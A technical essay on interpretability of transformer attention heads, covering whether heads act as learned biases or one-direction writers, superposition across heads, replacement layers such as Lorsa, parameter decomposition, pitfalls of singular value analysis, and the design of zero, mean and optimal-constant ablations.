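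*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains why a model might combine heads. Suppose the text contains "keep", and the model should predict "mind" after a later "in" but "bay" after a later "at". A head that attends back to "keep" writes the same vector from either position, because the OV matrix acts only on the source token, so one head can't raise "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". Two heads could take one pattern each, but if more patterns share a source token than there are heads, the model has to combine heads. With two heads that write p and q, a layer can write p, q or p + q, which gives three outputs from one source. A commenter on the post objects that a one-layer attention model isn't really a set of such patterns. If researchers assume the wrong list of jobs for the heads, the real jobs will look spread across heads even if they aren't.

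Superposition could hide even a perfect learned bias. Let u and w be orthogonal unit vectors. Head A writes u + w on half of the texts and u − w on the other half, and head B always writes the other of the two. Each head has a direction share of only 0.5, but their sum is 2u on every text. This example is extreme because B exactly cancels the varying part of A. In a more realistic case, the w parts would do something useful, and u would still be present in both heads without dominating either.

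A head can also have several jobs without any superposition. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) points out that heads differ from neurons in this way. An MLP neuron writes along a single direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to tell which one occurred. A head can write along a different direction for each job, so later layers can tell the jobs apart using only that head's output. If a head had three jobs, did each equally often and equally strongly, and wrote each along its own direction at right angles to the others, its direction share would be one third. It would fail the test for a fixed-direction head even though it writes along one fixed direction for each job.

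### Heads with several jobs

The broadest survey of what heads do is from 2024 and covers all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. For each layer, they placed the value averages of the 12 heads end to end in one vector z of 768 numbers, and trained an autoencoder to approximate it:

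z ≈ b + Σ_i f_i d_i

The vector b is fixed. The amounts f_i are never negative, and on average only 3 to 21 are positive at a given token, depending on the layer. Multiplying d_i by the layer's output weights gives one direction in the residual stream, so each term in the sum writes one fixed direction and can combine output from several heads.

To estimate how much each head contributes to an item, the researchers cut d_i into 12 slices of 64 numbers and compared their lengths:

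share of head k = |d_i,k| / Σ_j |d_i,j|

They then read examples of the ten items with the highest share for each head. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads. They concluded that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks.

Kissane and colleagues checked one head, head 2 in layer 10, separately without the autoencoder. Its items suggested that it both copies digits from earlier in the text and completes web addresses. To test this, they wrote artificial texts for each task and switched off the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing head 2 had the largest effect on the loss in both tasks.

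The 90% figure depends on human judgments about which items are related, and those judgments depend on how abstractly one describes the items. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed single-purpose heads for this reason. Looking at only ten items could also cause the opposite error, by missing a head's weaker jobs. Bias-like heads are also harder to detect because the autoencoder's own fixed vector b can absorb any constant part of the heads' outputs. If a head always wrote nearly the same vector, that vector might not appear among the items, and an inspector would see only the small variations around it.

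Some heads do seem to have a single role. *Copy Suppression* describes head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, which mainly lowers the score of a token that earlier layers predict and that already occurs in the text. This role holds across the whole training distribution and explains 76.9% of the head's impact. However, the head doesn't write one fixed direction, because it must write something different to suppress "Paris" than to suppress "seven".

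HeadVis, a tool that Anthropic released in May 2026, provides a newer example from Claude Haiku 3.5, a much larger model than GPT-2 small. It shows where a head attends across many ordinary texts instead of on one chosen task. Earlier work had identified an early head that helps compute the width of the current line of text, by attending from one newline to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that the same head does two other things:

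| Job | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Line width | A newline | A previous newline |
| Split years | "776" in 1776 | "1" |
| Split words | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |

These three jobs account for most of the examples the researchers saw. The head's queries, keys and outputs also form separate clusters for the three jobs in a principal component analysis. The researchers treat this analysis as a source of hypotheses rather than a test.

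The head plausibly writes one fixed direction when it handles split years. The source token is always "1", and in an early layer that token's vector has had little chance to pick up context, so the head probably writes nearly the same vector after every split year, scaled by the attention it gives. It can't do this for split words, because the source token changes from word to word. Measuring the whole head would mix the two cases.

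This job has an odd limit that the examples didn't reveal. When the researchers tried different years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits all years up to 1999 in the same way. A description based on typical texts can therefore misstate when a head does its job, even if it identifies the job correctly.

Luger and colleagues also studied a head in the middle of the model that seems to have a single job but many write directions. It helps answer multiple-choice questions, and more generally finds content that earlier layers have marked as relevant. Its OV matrix copies the content stored wherever the head attends. That this is all one job is the researchers' best guess, but they examined only a handful of examples and lack a description precise enough to test. If they are right, splitting every head into one-direction writers would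 divide some single jobs into several parts.

### Training one-direction writers to imitate a layer

Instead of looking for one-direction writers among the existing heads, one can train a new layer that contains nothing else. This is the idea of Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, the method behind the replacement layers with about 6,000 heads in Pythia-160M. For Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues used about 32,000 heads in each layer instead of 32. A Lorsa layer receives the same input as the original attention layer and works as follows:

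1. It computes attention weights much as an ordinary layer does, with queries and keys of the original size. To save parameters, a group of heads shares one set of query and key weights. Pythia's 6,000 heads form 96 groups of 64.
2. Each head h has a rank-one OV matrix, so it turns the tokens into a single number z_h, an attention-weighted average of what it reads from them.
3. The layer keeps the largest z_h at each token position (64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama) and sets the rest to zero.
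4. Each remaining head writes z_h u_h, where u_h is its fixed write direction, and the layer adds these vectors up.

Training minimises the squared difference between this sum and the original layer's output:

loss = average of |Lorsa(x) − original(x)|²

Every Lorsa head is a fixed-direction head by construction, and whether it works like a learned bias depends on z_h. He and colleagues force z_h to be non-negative, although its largest values are almost always positive even without this constraint. A Lorsa head can therefore write only non-negative multiples of its direction, so the part of the quotation-mark circuit that writes both positive and negative amounts would need two Lorsa heads.

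The new layers reproduce most of the original output, but they left 11% to 12% of its variance unexplained in a comparison of training setups. They do somewhat worse than sparse autoencoders on the same layers, as expected, because an autoencoder receives the output it has to reproduce. Both methods tend to fail on the same tokens. He and colleagues suspect that both miss something about how the model represents information, such as very rare features or parts that aren't sparse. The sparsity rule could also make a constant harder to reproduce, because a head that writes a small amount everywhere has to be among the 64 largest at a token to write anything there.

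Some Lorsa heads in Pythia look like attention sinks. The clearest example is head 4066 in layer 10, which attends to the marker at the start of the text. An automatic labelling method described heads in layers 4 and 7 the same way. Such a head would work like a learned bias only if its attention were steady and it were selected at nearly every position. Being labelled a sink does not establish either condition.

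Another group of heads, found in Llama, acts almost like a bias within a single text. In one of these heads, all later tokens in a sentence attend to words about the presidency, and others do the same for alcohol addiction or terms of service. He et al. suggest that these heads keep a topic active so that later predictions favour suitable vocabulary. If so, each head adds a fairly steady amount along one direction while its topic lasts, and nothing in texts about other topics. Such a head, averaged over a large dataset, would look like a fixed-direction writer with a very large relative spread.

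To find out where the Lorsa heads come from, the researchers expressed each one's output as a combination of the original heads' outputs, and counted how many original heads it takes to account for 90% of it. In Pythia-160M, the counts were:

| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa heads |
|---|---|
| One | About 1/2 |
| Two | About 1/4 |
| Three | About 1/8 |
| More than three | About 1/8 |

The head that predicts a repeated "you" belongs in the second row, since it draws almost equally on heads 0 and 7 in layer 5. According to the paper's main text, only about 25% of Lorsa heads spread over several original heads, but this breakdown from its appendix implies about half. On either figure, a large share of the one-direction writers come mainly from a single original head. But there are about 500 Lorsa heads for each original head (6,000 for 12), so hardly any original head could consist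 of just one Lorsa head.

### Splitting the weights into one-direction parts

Lorsa learns new weights. Adversarial parameter decomposition, which its developers at Goodfire abbreviate to VPD, splits up the weights that the model already has. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a language model with four layers, six attention heads per layer and 67 million parameters. The method has four steps:

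1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, plus a remainder that makes the sum exact. There may be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns.
2. Train a separate network to predict the causal importance g of each subcomponent at each token, from 0 (removing it changes nothing) to 1 (the model needs all of it).
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a number between its g and 1, and run the model. Some of these numbers are random. An adversary chooses others by searching for the combination that does the most damage.
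4. Adjust the subcomponents and the predicted importances so that the model's predictions change as little as possible. Further penalties keep the remainder small, the number of important subcomponents low, and each subcomponent important on as few tokens as possible.

The third step guards against a decomposition that works only when all the supposedly unimportant parts are removed together. For example, two subcomponents might cancel each other, so that removing both has no effect but removing only one does. VPD then has to count both as important.

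The 24 matrices yielded about 10,000 subcomponents that the model uses, of which an average of 205 are important at each token. With all 10,000 or so in place and the remainder left out, the model's loss rises only from 2.71 to 2.72. The loss is 2.84 when the unimportant subcomponents shrink by random amounts, and 2.99 when each shrinks all the way to its predicted importance. The last increase is substantial, because the original model had already reached a loss of 2.99 after about 9% of its training. The decomposition holds up much better against an adversary that takes about 20 search steps than against one that takes 160, after which the predictions bear no resemblance to the original model's.

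The output weights show most directly how VPD relates to fixed-direction heads. Let W be the output weights of all six heads side by side, and z their value averages placed end to end. One subcomponent of W has the form u rᵀ, so it adds

(r · z) u

to the residual stream. The write direction u is fixed, while r has 128 entries for each head and can read from all six. In the second layer (layer 1, counting from 0), W has 97 subcomponents in use, about 16 times as many as there are heads. One of them is active in titles and introductions, especially those of scientific papers. For this subcomponent to work like a bias, r · z would have to be nearly the same at every token, but its activity follows the type of text.

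Most of the query and key subcomponents in this layer have some weight in every head, and the value and output subcomponents appear similarly spread. Braun and colleagues call this weak evidence of a shared computation, since a head can contain weights that make no difference. They therefore tested a particular case, attention to recent tokens. Head 1 gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so it would normally be called a "previous token head", but other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. In several heads, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent match each other most strongly at short distances. They are important at 97% and nearly 100% of tokens, respectively. Removing this query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query subcomponents had little effect. Removing the match between the two from the attention scores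 eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had a moderate or strong amount of it.

This is good evidence that one mechanism directs attention in several heads at once, but each head seems to move different information. The heads' OV matrices read from largely different parts of the residual stream, overlapping about as much as random matrices would, and their write directions overlap only slightly more than chance.

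Other jobs are concentrated in fewer heads. A query subcomponent for verbs such as "is" and "seems" matches key subcomponents for "it" and "there", which helps detect phrases like "there is". Nearly all of the query subcomponent's weight is in head 3 and, to a lesser extent, head 5. One of the value subcomponents that tend to be important alongside these keys fires on the marker between documents. In an early layer, a value subcomponent that fires only on a fixed marker is another likely source of a nearly constant vector, although how much of it reaches the residual stream still depends on attention.

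### Whether the structure comes from the model

A replacement layer may have structure that the original lacks. Lorsa and sparse autoencoders on attention outputs can, by design, only produce components that write one direction, so finding thousands of them is not evidence that the model is built that way. As Luger and colleagues note, a job that needs many write directions, such as copying a repeated word, gets split across many learned parts when it might make more sense as one. Lorsa's "you" head could be one piece of a general copying mechanism that the model doesn't divide by word.

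Two Lorsa results can be read as support for this objection. When He and colleagues fixed the query and key weights at those of the original heads, the unexplained variance rose from about 11% to 12.4%. They take this to mean that Lorsa learns something the original weights don't contain. This helps it fit the output, but it also means that the new heads attend in ways no original head does. A Lorsa layer also has eight times as many parameters as the layer it imitates, and most of its heads stay inactive.

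The objection applies less to VPD because its parts add up to the original weights. But a matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in many ways, and the training penalties determine which one VPD finds. Braun and colleagues say they are not confident that their penalties are the best ones. Their method for grouping subcomponents into larger components would be the natural way to reassemble a copying mechanism, but they rarely used it in their analysis.

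Anthropic's researchers tried to build a replacement layer that would not fix the rank in advance. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, describe a layer with many heads, trained like Lorsa to match the original output, but with a penalty on each head:

penalty = (N_QK × N_OV)^β, with β between ½ and 1

N_QK is the sum of the singular values of the head's query-key product, and N_OV is the same sum for its OV matrix. The limits on β make the penalty favour splitting unrelated jobs between heads and keeping related ones together. For example, suppose β = 0.75 and a head handles two unrelated word patterns, each of which needs one singular value of 1 in both matrices. Both sums are 2, so the penalty is (2 × 2)^0.75, or 2.83. Two separate heads would have a penalty of 1 each, for a lower total of 2. If the head instead has to copy two kinds of content after matching either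 of two kinds of context, in every combination, its penalty is still 2.83, but covering the four combinations with rank-one heads would give a total of 4. The penalty would therefore produce one-direction writers only where the model's own computation separates into one-direction parts.

A working version would test the view much better than Lorsa does. Jermyn and colleagues found some heads for single word patterns and others that seemed to copy repeated text, but the results were always somewhat messy. They had trouble training large numbers of heads efficiently, had many settings to choose, and lacked a clear way to compare results. They think poorly optimised training is the most likely explanation, and that the approach could probably work, but not easily. They set it aside for simpler experiments.

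One of those experiments tested whether single jobs are spread across several heads. A multi-token transcoder learns features that each have one read direction, one write direction, and an attention pattern mixed from those of the original heads. The researchers trained versions with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, then trained others that limited each feature to one head. The restricted versions usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and their features attended between unrelated tokens more often. A restricted model should do somewhat worse in any case, so the loss of interpretability is perhaps the more informative result. Jermyn and colleagues consider the comparison moderate evidence for superposition and describe all of these findings as preliminary.

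Jermyn and colleagues also used the transcoders to look for a natural divide between jobs with one write direction and jobs with many. Features with the same mix of heads share an attention pattern and differ only in what they move, so a large cluster of them could be one job with many write directions. If one-direction jobs were a distinct kind, the clusters should form two separate groups, many very small ones and some large ones. Instead, cluster sizes followed a smooth power law with no gap. One-direction writers may therefore be one end of a continuum, in which case any count of them would depend on the chosen cutoff.

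HeadVis is more cautious about superposition than the earlier update. Luger and colleagues suspect that some jobs are spread over several heads, but say they have no confirmed example in a real language model of a behavior that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear when a few heads are examined together. They propose a smaller test that doesn't need superposition. The test would find weights for three heads that each do one job of the line-width head, then check that the three together reproduce its output. If the part for split years had an OV matrix of nearly rank one, without anyone imposing that rank, it would be a one-direction writer inside an ordinary head.

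## Does a low-rank matrix mean a one-direction output?

A head can write in several directions even if its OV matrix has one dominant singular value, and it can write in one direction even if the matrix has none. Both can happen because the vectors a real head reads aren't spread evenly over all directions.

### Why the inputs matter

The OV matrix from the earlier example has only two singular values, 5 and 0.5, so the top direction accounts for 25 / 25.25, or 99%, of the matrix's squared strength. If the head gives all its attention to a token whose dot product is 0.1 with the first read direction and 2 with the second, it writes 0.5 along the first write direction and 1.0 along the second. The top direction then accounts for only 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%, of the squared output.

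The weaker direction contributes more to the output here because the token's component along its read direction is 20 times as large as the component along the stronger direction's read direction. Any ratio above 10 would be enough. Differences of that size occur, for example, between the massive activations in Llama 2 7B and the other coordinates of the same token.

The same matrix could belong to a perfect fixed-direction head. If everything the head reads has those two dot products in the ratio 1 to 20, every output lies on the line through (0.5, 1.0), and the direction share is 1. But that line is 63 degrees away from the top write direction, so using the top singular vector alone would give the wrong direction.

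One can correct for this. A head's output is the OV matrix M applied to the attention-weighted average of what the head reads:

output_i = M x̄_i, where x̄_i = Σ_j a_ij x_j

Let C be the average of x̄_i x̄_iᵀ over many positions and texts. Then, leaving out biases,

direction share = largest eigenvalue of M C Mᵀ / sum of its eigenvalues

The strength share is the same formula with the identity matrix in place of C. Braun and colleagues make a related adjustment when they compare what different heads read and write, weighting each head's subspaces by the data. They also compare the raw OV matrices. Any such correction requires choosing texts and running the model, and the main advantage of reading the weights was avoiding that work.

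Correlations between inputs also affect what a singular vector means. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* includes a proof about a head that should attend to a token exactly when one feature is present in the query and another in the key. Training gives this head a rank-one query-key matrix, but its singular vectors are the features multiplied by the inverse of a covariance matrix. They point along the features only if the features are spread evenly. For example, if the possible features are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the singular vector for detecting the first is (0.6, −0.8). This is 53 degrees from the feature it detects and at right angles to the other feature, so the other feature doesn't affect the score. The proof doesn't cover OV matrices.

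### Weights without a dominant direction

Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, measured the mismatch for attention scores. For the heads of five models, Lee counted how many singular values hold 90% of the squared strength of the query-key matrix. Lee then did the same for the table of scores that each head produced on 256 tokens of text, after subtracting each row's average, which softmax ignores. The texts came from Dickens, Darwin, Shakespeare, Adam Smith and the King James Bible. These are the medians:

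| Model | Directions needed in the weights | Directions needed on text | Top direction's share in the weights | Top direction's share on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49 of 64 | 2 | 5% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38 of 64 | 8 | 6% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75 of 128 | 11 | 4% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 70 of 128 | 11 | 4% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B | 66 of 128 | 10 | 4% | 46% |

The weights have almost no dominant direction, yet a few patterns account for most of the scores. Lee attributes this to the data. In GPT-2, attention sinks may explain much of it. If every query has a higher score for the first token than for the rest, and equal scores for the rest, the table of scores has rank one after the subtraction, whatever the weights are.

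These results concern where heads attend. Lee leaves open how they carry over to outputs, which also depend on the value vectors, and reports that the dominant patterns change with every text. If a head writes only along u in one text, and equally strongly along a perpendicular direction w in another, its direction share is 1 in each text but 0.5 over the two together. It would look like a fixed-direction head if each text were measured separately.

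There is less evidence about values and outputs. According to *ReasonCACHE* (2026), in most heads in the final layer of a language model, less than half of the value dimensions account for 90% of the squared size of the value vectors. For a head with 128 dimensions, that could still be 60 directions.

*ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024) provides more relevant evidence because it measures the outputs of single heads, though in image models. The first principal component explains around 50% of the variance in early layers and around 10% in later ones. The variance is therefore spread unevenly across directions, especially in early layers, but is far from confined to one, though an individual head could be an exception.

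The same paper compares principal components with an estimate of dimension that allows for curved shapes, and finds that the outputs become less linear towards the end of the model. A low value for that estimate doesn't imply that the outputs use few directions. For example, points on a circle have one degree of freedom but spread equally across two directions.

### What subtracting the mean hides

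Subtracting the mean can hide the main direction even when the head's output isn't constant, as a learned bias would be. Suppose a head always writes 3 along one direction, plus either 0.2 or −0.2 along a perpendicular direction, equally often. Subtracting the mean removes the 3 and leaves only the 0.2 or −0.2, so principal component analysis assigns 100% of the variance to the second direction. Without the subtraction, the first direction holds 9 / 9.04, or 99.6%, of the squared output.

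Luger and colleagues give other reasons for caution about principal components. The directions with the most variance may not be the ones that affect the model, and a head's jobs may separate only in directions that the plot leaves out. They say a head could in principle be built to make the plot as misleading as possible, although in practice the plot has been a useful starting point. The outputs of their multiple-choice head form one continuous cloud, which didn't settle whether the head has one job or several. HeadVis also samples from the token pairs with the largest outputs, so if a head wrote a small constant everywhere and something large occasionally, the sample would contain mostly the large writes.

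GPT-2's layer norm subtracts the mean of a vector's 768 entries, so it removes anything a head writes along (1, 1, …, 1) before a later layer reads it. A singular value decomposition of the raw OV matrix could therefore find a strong write direction that has no effect. Subtracting each column's mean from W_O removes that component without changing the model's predictions. This doesn't work for Llama, because RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean.

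Such preparation can change weight-based results a lot. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* lists the 60 strongest connections between heads in GPT-2 small by composition score, once with the original weights and once after removing the column means and folding in the layer norm. Only 16 connections are on both lists, although the model makes the same predictions with either set of weights. With a measure that compares only subspaces, 57 of the 60 are on both lists, but this measure can't help find a dominant direction because it ignores the strengths of the directions within each subspace.

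Two people who decompose nominally the same matrix may also get different singular values depending on the software they use. TransformerLens used to prepare the weights in this way whenever it loaded a model, but the loader it introduced in April 2026 keeps the original weights unless the user asks otherwise.

### What a low-dimensional layer implies about its heads

Wang and colleagues measured the attention outputs of whole layers and found that about 60% of directions account for 99% of the variance. MLP outputs and the residual stream needed over 90%. They collected 10 million output vectors at a time from middle layers of models such as Llama 3.1 8B, using English text, Chinese text and code. They also kept only the strongest directions and measured how much of the model's performance remained. In Llama, recovering 95% of the performance lost by setting the output to zero took 25% of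 the directions for attention outputs and 78% for MLP outputs.

To find the cause, they split the variance into a part from the heads' values and a part from the output weights. Let z be the value averages of all heads placed end to end, and let W_O stand here for the output weights of the whole layer. For a unit vector e in the residual stream, with v = W_Oᵀ e,

variance of the output along e = |v|² × variance of z along v / |v|

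The factor |v|² depends only on the weights. It falls sharply for the weakest output directions, so Wang and colleagues attribute the low dimension to W_O. For the strongest directions, however, the output's variance closely follows the variance of z. The output weights therefore explain why many directions have almost no variance, but they don't explain why some directions dominate, and a fixed-direction head requires one dominant direction.

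Even an untrained output matrix has weak directions. In a 768 by 768 matrix of independent random numbers, the strongest 592 directions, about 77% of the total, hold 99% of the squared strength. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tracked the number of directions needed to reach 99% in a 12-layer model, for each of the four attention matrices, including W_O. The count started at 590 to 592 and was still between 550 and 575 after 30,000 training steps, a drop of 3% to 7%.

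Wang and colleagues' 60% should therefore be compared with a baseline nearer 77% than 100%. An MLP's output matrix typically has about four times as many inputs as outputs, and the baseline for a random matrix of that shape is over 95%. The shapes of the matrices may explain some of the gap between attention and MLP outputs. These baselines are rough because they assume that the inputs to each matrix are spread evenly.

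Attention outputs don't always have the lowest dimension. Wang and colleagues measured an entropy-based effective rank of 1,122 for attention outputs and 990 for the residual stream in the middle layer of Qwen3 4B.

None of this shows that a layer contains one-direction heads. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads per layer with 128 dimensions each, or 4,096 in total, and 60% of that is about 2,460. If each head wrote only one direction, the layer could use at most 32. To reach 2,460, the heads must use an average of about 77 directions each, or more if their directions overlap. The same total could come from 32 heads with about 77 directions each, or from three one-direction heads and 29 heads with about 85 each.

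The total could also be low because the heads' outputs overlap, even if every head uses all its dimensions. Wang and colleagues favour this explanation, citing the idea that several heads share a function. They also subtract the average output before counting dimensions, so a head that always wrote the same vector, as a learned bias does, would add nothing to the total.

### Sparsity depends on the coordinates

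The 64 entries of a head's value vector are arbitrary coordinates. For any invertible 64 by 64 matrix A, one can replace W_O with W_O A and W_V with A⁻¹ W_V, and the OV matrix stays the same:

(W_O A)(A⁻¹ W_V) = W_O W_V

The head's output stays the same, but the columns of its output matrix W_O can look completely different. For example, if the top 64 rows of W_O form an invertible block and A is the inverse of that block, the block becomes the identity matrix, which has 4,032 zeros. A sparse column of W_O is therefore not, by itself, evidence of how the model works.

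The singular vectors of the OV matrix don't depend on A, so it makes more sense to ask whether a write direction is sparse in the residual stream's coordinates. But the architecture doesn't make those coordinates special either, so sparsity in them is meaningful only if training has made them special. There is good evidence that it has for massive activations, GPT-2 small's position embedding, and Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models. In other cases, we would need similar evidence before concluding much from a sparse write direction.

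Even a head with a meaningfully sparse output matrix can write in many directions. If a head wrote each of its 64 value entries to a different residual coordinate with equal strength, its output matrix would have only 64 non-zero entries out of 49,152, but its 64 singular values would all be equal, which is as far from one dominant direction as the matrix can get.

### When singular vectors are unstable

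If two singular values are equal, their singular vectors aren't unique. Rotating the two read directions within their plane, and the write directions to match, gives an equally valid decomposition. If the values are close, a small change in the matrix can rotate the vectors by a large angle. For example, if a 2 by 2 matrix has 1 and 0.98 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, adding 0.01 to both zeros turns its singular vectors by 22.5 degrees. If the diagonal entries are 5 and 0.5, the same addition turns them by only 0.13 degrees.

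The lists of topics in GPT-2 medium do not appear to have this problem. One head's first 64 singular values fall roughly exponentially, as in the model's other heads, and none is very close to its neighbours. A plot of that head's singular values had made nearly all of them look close to either 10 or 0, which would mean the individual directions were arbitrary mixtures. The plot was misleading because it continued past the 64th value, where the limit on the matrix's rank makes the rest practically zero, and that sudden drop dominated the logarithmic scale.

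That is a good answer to the worry about numerical noise, but a weaker one for larger changes, such as those from further training. In the earlier example, where the values fall steadily from 10 to 0.6, each value is only about 4% smaller than the one before, so changes of a few per cent could mix neighbouring directions.

Heads with one dominant singular value are the safest case because a large gap between the first and second values keeps the top singular vectors stable. Instability is a bigger problem for someone naming twenty directions in one head than for someone looking for a head that writes only one.

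### An order for the checks

It makes sense to start with the check that takes the least work. The steps below show what a head writes and where its direction comes from, but finding out whether the model depends on that output requires intervening on the model as it runs.

1. **Weights.** Fold the layer norm into the weights, remove the column means of W_O if the model's layer norm subtracts the mean, and compute the singular values of the OV matrix. A dominant value makes the head a candidate. The lack of one doesn't rule the head out, since attention to an unchanging token can also fix the direction.
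2. **Outputs on broad data.** Record the head's output on a wide mix of texts, including code and several languages. Compute the direction share and relative spread without subtracting the mean, both for single texts and for all texts together. Then compare the best direction with the top write direction from the weights. If they differ, the inputs play a large part in setting the direction.
3. **A random or untrained matrix.** Compare the singular values with those of random matrices of the same shape. The baseline matters more for some models than for others: in preliminary work on query-key matrices, *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* finds that most GPT-2 heads use nearly as many directions as random matrices would, while larger models use fewer. For the outputs, keep the recorded token vectors and attention weights but put a random matrix in place of the OV matrix.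 If the direction share stays just as high, the fixed direction comes from what the head reads and where it attends, and the trained OV matrix only determines which direction it is.

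## What replacing the output with a constant proves

Measuring a head's outputs can show that they hardly vary, but not whether the rest of the model uses them. To test that, researchers replace the head's output and measure how much the model's predictions change. If the head works like a learned bias, a constant vector should work as well as the real output. But a constant would also work if the head were switched off, so one replacement isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

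### Four replacements

Let o(x) be what a head writes on input x. The table lists four possible replacements for o(x) and the error of each in the earlier example. The error is the average squared distance from o(x), and each head writes its two outputs equally often.

| Replacement | New output | Error if the head writes 2.5u or −0.5u | Error if the head writes 4u or 3.4u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3.25 | 13.78 |
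| Dataset mean | μ, the average of o(x) | 2.25 | 0.09 |
| Projection onto one direction | (w · o(x)) w | 0 | 0 |
| Value from another input | o(x′) | 4.5 | 0.18 |

Here w is the unit vector from the direction-share calculation and x′ is another text picked at random. Replacing the output with o(x′) always gives twice the error of replacing it with the mean, because the real output and its replacement vary independently. The advantage of o(x′) is that the head does write it on some text, whereas the first head never writes its mean of 1u.

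*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls a replacement total if it contains no information about the current input. Replacing the head's output with zero, its mean or its value on a random other input is total. The projection onto w is not total, because it keeps the signed amount the head writes along w. It tests whether the head needs more than one direction, while a total replacement tests whether the head needs to respond to the input at all.

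Researchers can use a matched text, such as the same sentence with different names, instead of a random one. This changes less of the head's output and disturbs later layers less. But they have to devise suitable pairs for each task, and the words the two sentences share can reveal part of the answer.

### What each view predicts

If the model uses whatever the head writes, the accounts of these heads lead to different patterns of harm:

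| What the head does | Zero | Dataset mean | Projection | Another input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies a learned bias | Harm | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| Is switched off | No harm | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| Writes one direction in varying amounts | Harm | Harm | No harm | Harm |
| Has several functions | Harm | Harm | Harm | Harm |

Only the zero replacement can distinguish a learned bias from a switched-off head. Telling a fixed-direction head from one with several functions requires the projection. Sun and colleagues set the massive activations of Llama 2 7B to zero and, separately, to their averages. The results matched the pattern for a learned bias, but the replacements changed the input to the heads rather than the output of any one head. In Gu and colleagues' work, models with a zero-value key fit the pattern for switched-off heads, but that test didn't isolate a single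 head either.

A head that is inactive on most texts will fail these tests if the dataset includes the texts where it is active. One would first have to sort the inputs by how much attention the head gives to the sink, then test each group separately.

If the weights reveal these heads, the projection should do no harm even when w is the top write direction of the OV matrix rather than a direction fitted to the recorded outputs. If the projection is harmless with the fitted direction but not with the one from the weights, the head does write along one line, but the matrix alone doesn't determine which line.

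Testing single heads can give the wrong answer if the head is the wrong unit of analysis. In the earlier example of superposition, head A writes u + w or u − w and head B always writes the other, so together they write 2u. Replacing A alone with its mean, u, changes the total to 2u + w or 2u − w, so it never equals 2u. Replacing both heads with their means leaves the total at 2u. The pair supplies a learned bias, although each head seems to have several functions.

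### Which constant to use

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to the model, so there is no reason to expect it to represent a neutral state. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains why zero tends to do more damage than the mean. All components share the residual stream, so zeroing even a head that is irrelevant to a task can give later, relevant components inputs unlike any they normally receive. In its experiments, models pruned with zeros had to keep more components to perform well than models pruned with means.

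If a head acts as a learned bias, replacing its output with zero would do more damage than replacing it with its mean, though most researchers treat this extra damage as a nuisance. Anyone looking for such a head should therefore report both results side by side.

The few direct comparisons suggest that, for heads that matter to a task, replacing the output with zeros often does only slightly more damage than replacing it with its mean. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested both on the five heads of Llama 3.1 8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The average drop on GSM8K was 40.6 with zeros and 36.3 with means, and on simple arithmetic it was 60.2 and 55.4. Removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6%. Most of the damage from removing the five important heads must come from the part of their output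 that varies, so they are not learned biases.

Zero and mean replacement may be practically the same for some models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed the 1% of units most involved in various rules of English grammar and compared the drops in accuracy under each replacement. The drops correlated at 0.988 or more for Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2. The mean activation was close to zero in the models with high correlations, but often far from zero in GPT-2. That makes GPT-2 a better model for finding learned biases. However, the study used a single mean for all units in all layers, and that mean can be near zero even if individual units have large positive and negative means that cancel out.

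The mean is not necessarily the best constant. Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a model. It can delete information that the component normally supplies, or it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing might make the model treat the text as a different text, or put later layers into a state that never occurred in training. A total replacement always deletes all the information the component provides about the input, so if one total replacement does more damage than another, the difference must come from spoofing.

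To keep spoofing to a minimum, they search for the constant a* that does the least damage:

a* = the vector a that minimises the average loss when a replaces o(x)

The best constant, a*, is the vector that gives the lowest expected loss when it replaces the head's output, with loss measured against the original model's predictions. It is estimated by gradient descent, starting from the head's mean output. No replacement that is independent of the input can do better than a*, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses for constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest value.

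They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did 33.0% as much damage as replacing it with the mean, 17.7% as much as using a value from another input, and 11.1% as much as using zero. By these figures, a value from another input does roughly twice as much damage as the mean, about what we would expect from the squared errors.

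A head that fails the test with the mean may therefore still pass with a better constant. Passing would show that the model doesn't need the head's output to vary with the input on that task, but not that the head normally writes a constant. The search could also find a vector unlike anything the head writes, because it optimizes all 768 numbers for the task. To support a claim about a learned bias, a* should be close to the mean and should still work on texts not used in the search.

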